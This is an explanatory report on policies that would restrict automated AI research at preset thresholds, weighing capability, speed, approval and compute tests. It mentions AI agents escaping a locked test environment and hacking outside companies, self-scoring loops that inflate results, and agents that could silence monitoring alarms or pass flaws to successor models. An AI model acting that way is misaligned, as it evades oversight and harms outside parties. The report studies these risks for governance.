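# Threshold-based restrictions on automated AI research and development

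## What does it mean to restrict automated AI research at a threshold?

AI companies use their AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and look for faults in training runs, and they do more of this work with each release. A threshold-based restriction lets companies automate this work freely until the automation crosses a threshold set in advance. Crossing it triggers a response, also set in advance, such as slowing the research, putting more people in charge of it, or moving staff and computing power to something else.

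Automated AI research here means any use of AI systems to do or speed up the research and engineering behind new AI systems. It ranges from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to full automation, in which AI systems run the whole process. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Institute for Progress, also distinguishes partial from full automation. Recursive self-improvement goes beyond full automation to a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. Most threshold proposals concern the stages between accepting suggested code and recursive self-improvement.

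### The work that AI can take over

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Developers also have to train and test the full-sized model.

Research starts with a choice of what to try, such as a new training technique or a different mix of data. An AI system can propose ideas or rank other people's. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports a test of this kind of judgement. Anthropic's staff selected 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with what the researchers did. It preferred those of the best model of April 2026 64% of the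 time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Then comes the code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing.

For experiments, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The average speedup was about 3× in May 2025 and about 52× in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. (The size of these multiples depends on how much slack the starting code contains. They are good for comparing one model with another and say little about real training runs.)

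A large training run spreads over many machines, and people monitor it and step in when something fails. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems do this, though Anthropic offers one anecdote. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude tested settings one at a time and found the single debugging flag responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that people would have needed two to three days.

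The last step is evaluation, which means finding out what the model can do, whether it is dangerous, and whether an apparent improvement is real. AI systems already draw graphs, spot patterns across runs, and grade other AI systems, as Claude did in the test of wrong turns. Automating evaluation is awkward because people rely on its results to check all the other steps.

### Why twice the productivity is not twice the progress

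People who argue about automation tend to conflate the share of tasks that AI systems do, the gain in each researcher's productivity, and the acceleration of AI progress, meaning the current rate of progress divided by some past rate. One of these can be large while another is small.

In a hypothetical laboratory, a typical project takes ten weeks, with four weeks of human work and six weeks of waiting for experiments to run on the laboratory's chips. If an AI assistant doubles the staff's productivity, the human work takes two weeks instead of four, but the waiting still takes six. The project then takes eight weeks, so research is 1.25 times as fast. Suppose also that only two thirds of the yearly improvement in the laboratory's models comes from research, and the rest comes from training on more chips, which the assistant does not speed up. Doubling the staff's productivity then makes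 overall progress ⅔ × 1.25 + ⅓, or about 1.17, times as fast.

The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

Real laboratories are less rigid than the invented one, because quicker researchers can also make better use of the chips they have. Ryan Greenblatt allowed for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written after Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. His rough formula is

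$$\text{research speed} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is how many times faster the staff effectively work and *C* is the growth in computing power for experiments. With *C* unchanged, staff who work four times as fast give research about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt, too, credits research with about two thirds of AI progress, so progress as a whole goes about 1.75 times as fast. To double it, the staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

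He is openly unsure of the exponents, and also finds 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. With the same fourfold gain, the formula puts progress at about 2.1 times the old rate if the exponent is 0.7, and about 1.3 times if it is 0.3. A rule that takes effect when progress doubles would apply in the first case but be far from applying in the second.

Published figures for Anthropic show how widely these measures can differ within one company. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the code figure overstates productivity and the poll result is somewhat high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, started from the eightfold rise in code.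 Under a standard economic model, the productivity gain is the square root of eight, about 2.8, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and AI helped with nothing else. Applying Greenblatt's exponent to that gain implies research about 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa's estimate would fall to around 2 if AI-written code is nearly twice as verbose as human code, and it would rise if AI helps with more than coding. Greenblatt's guess in April was lower, about 1.55, which his formula converts into progress only 1.2 times as fast. People who use the same formula can therefore disagree widely about its inputs.

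These estimates compare research with AI to the same research without it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. A company also adds chips and staff over a year, so a comparison with the past doesn't isolate the effect of automation.

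Automation could also rise a long way without speeding up progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that a company may need more and more automated labour just to keep its old pace, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Fist and colleagues accept that even full automation might only continue the present trend.

### What the line can measure

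A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A hypothetical one might restrict research that carries more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills a thousand people. It is defined by the harm people care about, but it is very hard to apply because nobody has a complete list of the ways such a disaster could happen. A sensible test for any risk threshold, included in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it.

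Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are easier to observe because they are stated as something an AI system can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has one for AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept capability thresholds as a way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They would use thresholds based on training compute only as a first filter to find models that need a closer look.

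A rate-of-progress threshold is defined by how fast AI capabilities improve compared with a past trend. The same Anthropic policy includes one as an alternative trigger. It requires overall capabilities to improve at double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra chips or staff, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

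AI progress compounds, so two years of gains multiply rather than add. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would therefore mean a gain of about 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. Anthropic's earlier wording was about compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic changed the text in April 2026 to rule out that reading. Greenblatt calculates that doubling productivity would speed up progress by only about 30%.

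An outright ban avoids these measurement problems because it applies regardless of what the research turns out to do. But its drawbacks begin immediately, even if the danger never arrives. Fist and colleagues give the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive everyone else of computing power they could have put to good use. With no rule, each company chooses its own speed while watching its rivals. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not promising to meet its own industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused and others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

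A threshold rule places little burden on companies until one of them crosses the threshold, which is most of its appeal. But it depends on somebody noticing the crossing in time, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Fist and colleagues reviewed the categories of information that would help and found that US law requires very little public disclosure of it. The rule also has to define more than a numerical threshold. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

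### The call for a way to slow down

The current proposal grew out of "Pacing the Frontier", a short open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

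The statement passed 1,200 signatures within about a day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The signatories were still a small minority of staff. An early count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put them at roughly 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, including DeepMind.

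Two earlier events partly explain the timing. A week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

By signing, the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. They disagreed on whether anyone should use those means. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. For both to sign, the text had to leave open when and how to slow down.

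Fist and colleagues took up those questions nine days later. They read "pace" in the statement as the capacity to limit the speed of automated AI research, found the term vague, and proposed a narrower, conditional meaning with two parts. The first is to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them by careful analysis. The second is to give companies incentives, if research exceeds a threshold, to move resources out of those activities and into either spreading existing AI or work that makes further automation safer. Under such a rule, research could still go much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues also hope that concrete thresholds would help people who disagree about the limits of automation to compromise.

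They set a separate test for policies that the government might adopt now, before anyone has crossed anything. Such a policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers never materialise;
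4. avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

A binding limit on research today would have trouble with the third of these, and Fist and colleagues do not ask for one. They say explicitly that they are not arguing that the current automation of AI research justifies implementing their approach. For now they want preparation, including guidelines from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, that would contain risk thresholds and plans for responding to a breach. A breach would only trigger "consideration" of moving resources, so officials and companies would still have to decide whether to act.

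## Which automated research activities could cause severe harm?

Fist and colleagues leave open which research activities a threshold should cover. Answering that question requires working out how research inside a company could hurt people outside it, and then finding a test that identifies that research. The proposed tests differ widely, and a test that covers one dangerous activity often misses another.

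### How research inside a company could hurt people outside it

Fist and colleagues describe two routes to harm. Automation could speed up research, which would bring on dangers that might otherwise come much later. It could also leave people overseeing less of the research, which would make those dangers worse and could add new ones.

Faster AI research can cause harm by bringing dangerous capabilities into use before defences are ready. In a hypothetical case, a leading company's model shows a new skill at breaking into computers twelve months before criminals can get a model with the same skill. Hospitals and power companies need nine months to protect themselves, so they finish three months early. If AI progress goes twice as fast, the warning shrinks to six months, and criminals have three months to attack unprotected systems, using a model no more dangerous than the one they would have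 got later anyway.

It takes much less than a doubling to use up the margin. If the warning shrinks in proportion to the acceleration *a*, the defenders finish in time only while

$$a \le \frac{W}{D}$$

where *W* is the warning at the old pace and *D* is the time the defences take. In the hypothetical case *W*/*D* is 12/9, so progress that is a third faster leaves no time to spare.

Nobody knows *W* or *D* for the capabilities that matter most. Fist and colleagues worry especially about "offense-dominant" fields, where defenders can't develop or deploy protection in time. Biology may be one, since current models already outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, while a new vaccine still has to be tested in trials and manufactured. In computer security, Anthropic's Mythos model was a marked improvement over earlier models, and in the most worrying scenario,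 improvements of that size would come every week or even every day.

Automated research can also cause harm by outpacing human oversight. A hypothetical laboratory makes 200 changes a month to its training code, and its reviewers can read 100 of them carefully. If one change in a thousand contains a serious flaw, about 0.1 flawed changes a month go in unread. If AI agents raise the number of changes to 800 and the reviewers still read 100, about 0.7 flawed changes a month go in unread. That is seven times as many, even though the agents make no more mistakes per change than people did.

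When an AI model is used in AI research, its flaws can pass into later models. A model with a bad habit may write training data for the next model or grade its answers, and the successor then learns the habit. If the company also uses the first model to test the successor, the tests may miss the problem. Several generations later, the staff may have to retrace a lot of work to find its source.

Small versions of this have already happened in research systems. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a model that trained against itself and scored the results with its own judge. The judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, while accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, yet the robot never completed the task. In both cases, the researchers noticed because they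 had kept a measure that the system was not using to improve itself. A company that also automates its evaluations might not have such a measure.

Loss of control is the outcome people most often associate with automated AI research. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, attributes the danger to a lack of human control combined with AI agents that go rogue, not to self-improvement itself. OpenAI's agents escaped containment in July 2026, and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious containment failures. These incidents do not show that automated research caused the behaviour, but they make it more plausible that a company could lose track of models that improve faster than its monitoring does. The danger would be greater if a company put a model with harmful tendencies in charge of developing its successor.

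Power could also build up inside one company. If automation lets a company improve its models much faster than it releases them, the gap between the models its staff can use and those available to everyone else will widen. Fist and colleagues suggest that this could give the company economic dominance, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion, though they call the risk speculative. If automation also reduced the company's staff, fewer people would be in a position to object. Releasing the models sooner would narrow the gap, but it would also give attackers the same capabilities sooner.

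These claims rest more on argument than on measurement. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that the risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence, and Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. There is also no record of accidents to draw on, so policymakers who want to restrict particular activities have to choose them mostly by reasoning about how each could cause harm.

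### Could automation protect people too?

The main reply to these worries is that AI systems can also speed up safety research and defence, which makes *D* in the race above smaller too. If defenders speed up as much as attackers do, they keep their margin.

The reply has some good evidence on the research side. Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and let them propose and test their own hypotheses. According to Fist and colleagues, the models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. In another experiment the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, as reported in ifeng's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary on self-improving AI. Sonnet tried more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it brought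 the early version's scores on a fixed set of alignment tests close to those of the released model. (Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers intend.)

That result is impressive, but the oversight route gives some reason to distrust it. Sonnet used the test results to choose what to try next, so a high score could partly reflect tuning to the test. Chen and colleagues recommend that evaluators use tasks that were not used to choose the changes, and a grader that does not share the errors of the one used during development.

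Defence outside the laboratory is harder to speed up. Suppose defenders spend three of the nine months in the earlier example finding a fix and six installing it in thousands of hospitals. AI that triples the speed of finding the fix cuts the total to seven months. If progress is twice as fast, the defenders have six months' warning, so they are still a month late. Speeding up installation would help them more than speeding up the search for a fix.

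ifeng is sarcastic about the companies' version of the reply: the more dangerous AI becomes, the stronger the defensive models have to be, and the more chips and capital their makers need. The companies do benefit from the argument, although that doesn't make it wrong. It does mean that a rule restricting all automated research would stop some of the work that makes the rest safer, so the choice of test matters.

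### Human approval

The earliest of the current proposals uses human approval as its test. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line also covers creating a new system of similar or greater ability.

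This rule is demanding if read strictly. It concerns what a system is able to do, so a company could break it by having a model that could improve itself, even if the company never let the model try. A system that needed a person's permission but not their help would also break the rule, since the scientists asked for both approval and assistance. Read loosely, the rule is almost impossible to break while people still supply the chips and start the training run.

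Neither reading settles what counts as approval. An engineer who studies one change for a day and one who clicks through forty in a morning have both given approval. The number of people involved is also a weak indicator of how closed the development loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, allows for a highly closed loop in which people still participate substantially, provided that the company evaluates and integrates the AI systems' contributions efficiently. OpenAI may already be partway to such a loop. According to Scribner, an employee told Axios that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people directed.

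*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly suggests specifying both how much people are involved and at which stages. A person who chooses the research question has a different kind of control from one who decides whether the finished model may be used. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) define recursive self-improvement as an AI system proposing, implementing, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor, without human involvement at any of these steps. This definition is clear enough to apply, but a company could escape it by leaving a person at just one step, even if that person had no time to do the job properly.

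Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues (2025) tried to build something more practical on the red line in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They point out that the criteria for meaningful human approval are unclear. Instead of defining approval, they list what a developer should be able to do:

1. understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, even as AI takes over those processes;
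2. detect AI agents inside the company that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs;
3. quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research;
4. protect its critical AI software from theft by outsiders, staff or AI systems.

The proposal has two thresholds. Understanding, detection and disclosure become necessary when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Protection against theft becomes necessary when AI could rapidly and autonomously improve to catastrophic capabilities. It makes sense to treat theft separately because a thief who steals software that can improve itself may soon have something much more dangerous than what they stole, without needing a research staff.

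Much depends on how "significantly" is interpreted there. A company whose model writes most of its new code has arguably crossed the first threshold already, but another company could argue that writing code is not AI development in the relevant sense. The safeguards have an advantage over the red line because none of them requires anyone to stop. Applying them too early places only a moderate burden on a developer, so the threshold's exact position matters less.

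### Which part of the research, and who is in charge of it

Another approach is to ask which stage of research AI has taken over. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a scheme of this kind in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They want to achieve recursive self-improvement, not restrict it; Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* gives the rising cost of developing AI as one motive. Their scheme has five levels:

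1. AI carries out improvements that people have designed.
2. AI finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what it should learn next.
4. AI turns feedback from its use in the real world into lasting changes.
5. AI redesigns the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels, placing 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29 papers) at Level 5, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The Level 5 count shouldn't cause alarm, because the level describes what a system changes, not how well the change works, and nobody has yet solved the problem of sustaining gains across successive generations of models.

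The levels are not a reliable ranking of danger, which is a good reason not to draw a legal line at, say, Level 4. According to The Rundown AI, even at Level 5 people can set the objectives, protect the evaluations, decide what resources the system gets and veto a release. An AI system that follows a human recipe to train a successor, however, is at Level 1 even if nobody checks the result. The levels also leave out speed. A Level 2 system that works through a thousand fixes a week could shorten the warning time more than a Level 5 system that redesigns its methods once a year.

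*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, proposes a different set of five tiers for regulation. Ordinary research assistance would carry no extra duties. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. Systems that form their own hypotheses and modify their own structure would face outside tests and limits on their resources and permissions. Developers would need a special licence and continuous audits if AI did most of the research, and they could not pursue full self-improvement without supervision. The article also proposes splitting up the loop so that no system judges its own changes, which would directly address the shared blind spot.

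The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, is examining what should fall outside such schemes. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs its AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model may be harmless as a coding assistant and risky when it controls a training run. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines true recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code in a way that makes it meaningfully more capable, then using the improved version to make further improvements.

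In principle, the second part excludes a lot. For example, it excludes an AI system that finds a faster way to sort data if nobody has used the result to improve the AI. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a long technical survey, makes the same distinction and adds that a change has to last. This excludes a model that gets a better answer by thinking for longer, because the model is unchanged the next time someone uses it.

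Inside an AI company, however, the second part of the definition is met almost automatically. Staff start using each new model for research soon after it works, so any AI contribution that makes the next model meaningfully better will, within months, help produce the one after that. The two-part definition therefore covers much of routine development, and what it excludes depends on how "meaningfully" is interpreted.

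If a regulator asked for proof that an AI system had become better at improving itself, the proper experiment would be what Chen and colleagues call a swap test. Evaluators give an earlier and a later version of the improving system the same starting model and budget, then compare the successors they produce. Of the 26 studies Chen and colleagues found that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four had made this comparison. Researchers who want to demonstrate recursive improvement seldom run the test, and a company that would face restrictions if its system passed has even less reason to run it.

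The Institute for Security and Technology finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It also expects AI self-improvement to come from many compounding improvements in models, tools and the software that connects them, which is a reason to doubt that any single activity is the right one to restrict.

### Capability, speed and computing power

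A capability test would restrict research according to what it makes an AI system better at. It would limit research to improve a model's skill at attacking computer networks, but not research to improve its weather forecasts. This kind of test most directly targets the harm that people want to prevent. It also leaves the most useful research unrestricted, which matters if the aim is to keep benefiting from AI.

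Much AI research is not aimed at any particular capability. A better training method may improve a model's programming, biology and Portuguese all at once. Finding faults in a company's own code also takes much the same skill as finding them in someone else's. The most important capability on the list would probably be AI research itself, where routine development is hard to tell from self-improvement.

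The next candidate is speed. Fist and colleagues raise the possibility of limiting activities above a certain speed, which would most directly address the route to harm through faster progress. But speed is an odd property to test in a single activity, because a much faster agent may hardly affect the company's overall progress. Progress is easier to define for the company as a whole, but measuring it at that level does not identify which activity to restrict, and can detect faster progress only after it has happened.

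Computing power is much easier to observe than human attention or the purpose of an experiment. Chips use electricity, companies keep records of what runs on them, and a full-sized training run is hard to hide from the people who operate the data centre. But computing power is only loosely related to danger. Sonnet's work on Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 examples, which is very little data by industry standards. A company may also spend an enormous amount on a training run that follows last year's recipe exactly. Clymer and colleagues use computing power for a more modest purpose, to detect agents doing something nobody authorised.

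### Applying the tests to four activities

We can see how far the tests disagree by applying them to four activities. Agents that debug training code look for the cause of a crash and suggest a fix. Automated tuning tries many values for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes after each batch of examples, and keeps the ones that work best. Agents may also propose and test new training methods, which a person then accepts or rejects. Finally, agents may train a successor without human review. They choose the data, run the training, test the result and put the new model to work.

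| Activity | Human approval | Stage of research | Capability | Speed | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging training code | Allowed if a person checks the repair | Allowed: routine engineering | Allowed: no particular capability | Unclear: hours instead of days, but little effect on overall progress | Allowed: the debugging itself needs little |
| Automated tuning | Restricted on a strict reading: nobody approves each trial | Allowed: people fixed the goal | Depends on what the goal measures | Restricted if the rule counts trials | Restricted if there are many large trials |
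| Proposing and testing training methods | Allowed: a person decides what to adopt | Restricted: AI supplies the ideas | Unclear: may improve everything | Restricted if it speeds up overall progress | Often allowed: early tests can be small |
| Training a successor without review | Restricted | Restricted if AI also designs the process | Depends on the successor | May be allowed: training can take months | Restricted for a full-sized model, perhaps not for a small adjustment |

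Automated tuning of settings such as the learning rate is the clearest example of an activity that a test could wrongly restrict. Engineers have used it since long before AI agents existed, and few people would call it dangerous. Yet a rule that required approval for every change would cover it, and a limit on computing power might too. It would be silly to have a person approve each value. The Huxiu article on regulation offers a better approach, which is to require isolation and logs, as long as people set the goal.

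Agents that propose training methods are the hardest case. A strict approval rule would still allow their work, because a person chooses which methods to adopt. Approval may be adequate protection against hidden flaws if that person understands the method, but it doesn't protect against harm from rapid progress. A company could approve a hundred good ideas a month, understand every one, and still produce dangerous capabilities faster than hospitals can prepare.

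Debugging is mostly safe, but the code for a training run can include monitoring for misbehaviour. If an agent silences a true alarm, it removes a safeguard, and a busy reviewer might mistake the change for a small repair to a false alarm. The risk depends on which part of the code the agent may change. Restricting changes to monitoring and evaluation code would deal with this and place little burden on anyone.

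Nearly everyone wants to restrict training a successor without review, but some tests could miss it. A slow, careful project could stay within a speed limit. A small adjustment to an existing model could stay within a limit on computing power and still pass on a harmful tendency. Human approval is the best of the five tests for this activity, provided that the approver has the time and independent evidence to say no.

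Requiring approval for individual activities addresses flaws that pass unseen into later models, while limiting the company's overall research speed addresses capabilities that arrive before the defences. A rule with only one of these measures would leave the other route to harm open. It therefore makes sense to require approval for a short list of activities (changes to evaluations, changes to monitoring, and training a successor) and to measure speed separately for the whole company. Measurements of computing power use could then help inspectors find undeclared training runs.

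### When safety research counts as self-improvement

A broad definition of self-improvement would cause problems well before anyone trains an unsupervised successor. Suppose a law covers any AI system that produces data or judgements used to train another AI system, which seems a reasonable description of self-improvement. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) describes synthetic data and AI judges as already standard building blocks of the leading models, so the law would cover practically every frontier developer on its first day.

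A strict rule would also cover Sonnet's work on Opus 4.8. In that experiment, an AI system devised training methods, produced the data, trained a stronger model and measured the result, all within about 60 hours. The work looks like the start of the loop that people fear under the stage and speed tests, but it looks fine under the capability test because its aim was better behaviour. A company might have to stop such work under the rule, even though Fist and colleagues list safety research among the areas to which a company should move staff and chips when its AI development is being paced.

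Safety research is too hard to define for an exemption to solve this problem. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. A method that lets a weak model improve a strong one's behaviour might also improve the strong model's ability to program. An exemption would give every company a reason to describe its projects as safety work, sometimes sincerely.

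The exemption could depend on where the results go rather than on what the researchers intend. Agents could study and modify models in a closed test environment, but the company would need approval before using the resulting method or data in a model that does other work. The Sonnet experiment could go ahead under that rule, but someone would have to check its results with independent tests before they were used in a released model or one that helps with further research. The rule's weakness is that agents could escape the test environment, as some have before.

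### A precedent from biology

The US government has already tried to restrict research by listing activities. In 2011 two groups of scientists reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, which made it urgent to decide who should oversee such work. The policy that followed in 2012 applied to federally funded research only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and researchers could reasonably expect it to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or making a vaccine less effective. Reviewers also had to judge that someone could directly misuse the results to do serious harm.

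This design kept the rule narrow. A laboratory could study how a listed virus causes disease without triggering the full set of restrictions, because it wasn't trying to make the virus more dangerous. But the policy also missed experiments to make the SARS and MERS viruses more transmissible, because those viruses were not on the list.

In October 2014 the government went further and paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, and the agency later exempted ten of them. So officials decided that nearly half of the projects stopped by the broader rule should continue. The pause ended in 2017, a wider policy followed in 2024, and in May 2025 a presidential order told officials to revise or replace that policy.

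An AI rule could combine conditions as the biological policy does. It might apply when agents change how a company trains or tests its models, the change could plausibly improve a listed capability such as attacking computer networks, and nobody outside the project has examined the change. Debugging and most tuning would be exempt. The biological policy also suggests giving officials a quick way to grant exceptions, because the first version of the capability list will probably be wrong.

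A list of restricted activities would be harder to write and enforce for AI than for biology. Biologists could list dangerous viruses by name, but a new training method can't be named until a person or an AI agent has invented it. The US government could enforce its biological rules by withholding research grants, but the leading AI companies pay for their own research, so AI restrictions would need some other means of enforcement. Inspectors would also need access to work that now happens entirely in private.

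## How can risk analysis set a threshold?

Even a rule that covers the right activities needs a threshold for how much automated research is too much. Engineers in older industries have a standard method for setting such thresholds. They decide how much risk is tolerable, model how harm would occur, and look for the point at which risk exceeds the tolerable level. In AI research, that point could be a capability or a speed of progress.

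### Deciding how much risk to accept

The tolerable level of risk depends on how people weigh possible deaths against the benefits of a technology, so no calculation can supply it. Regulators in other industries have still set numerical limits, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung collect many of them in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. US aviation guidance allows a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. For each plant, Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries have two limits like these, and a company whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

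Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country. Copying would be little help in choosing a limit for AI, because existing limits vary so widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, they range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion a year. Some regulators are also deliberately stricter about large accidents. Under a Dutch nuclear rule, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. A cost-benefit analysis would be more principled, but when maritime regulators tried one, they used company revenue to measure benefits. Revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

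Koessler and colleagues would rather regulators chose the level than companies did, because people outside the companies would bear most of the harm. They also describe a problem with measuring only the risk a company adds. If the company assumes its rivals will continue regardless, its own contribution looks small, and every rival can reason the same way.

### Turning a risk into a capability

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to:

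1. define risk thresholds, as a principled basis for decisions;
2. use those risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds;
3. rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide what to develop or release.

They favour capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are unreliable. A company can test whether a model can break into a simulated network. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many criminals would use the model, how well their targets can defend themselves, and what happens after a break-in. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers.

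Without a risk threshold, a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from hacking than from persuasion. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold needlessly strict, for instance when good defences would stop most attacks.

The risk estimate is supposed to inform the decision without determining it. A company with good reason to distrust a worrying estimate might leave its capability threshold unchanged. Crossing a risk threshold could also require something milder than a halt, such as notifying the board or a regulator, or running more tests.

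### Counting the harm

The modelling step usually relies on a simple formula. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for each route to harm as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *E*[*H*] is the expected harm per year, *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from each success, in money or in casualties. To find the harm that AI adds, they subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it, then sum over all the routes.

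In an invented case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from hospitals. If 2% succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. With a new AI model, the criminals make 1,500 attempts a year and 4% succeed, so the model raises the expected harm by $20 million, to $30 million a year.

The company can reverse the same calculation to find a threshold. If society will tolerate only $5 million of added harm, and the criminals still make 1,000 attempts, the success rate must not rise above 3%. The company would then look for the test score that corresponds to a 3% success rate and use it as its capability threshold.

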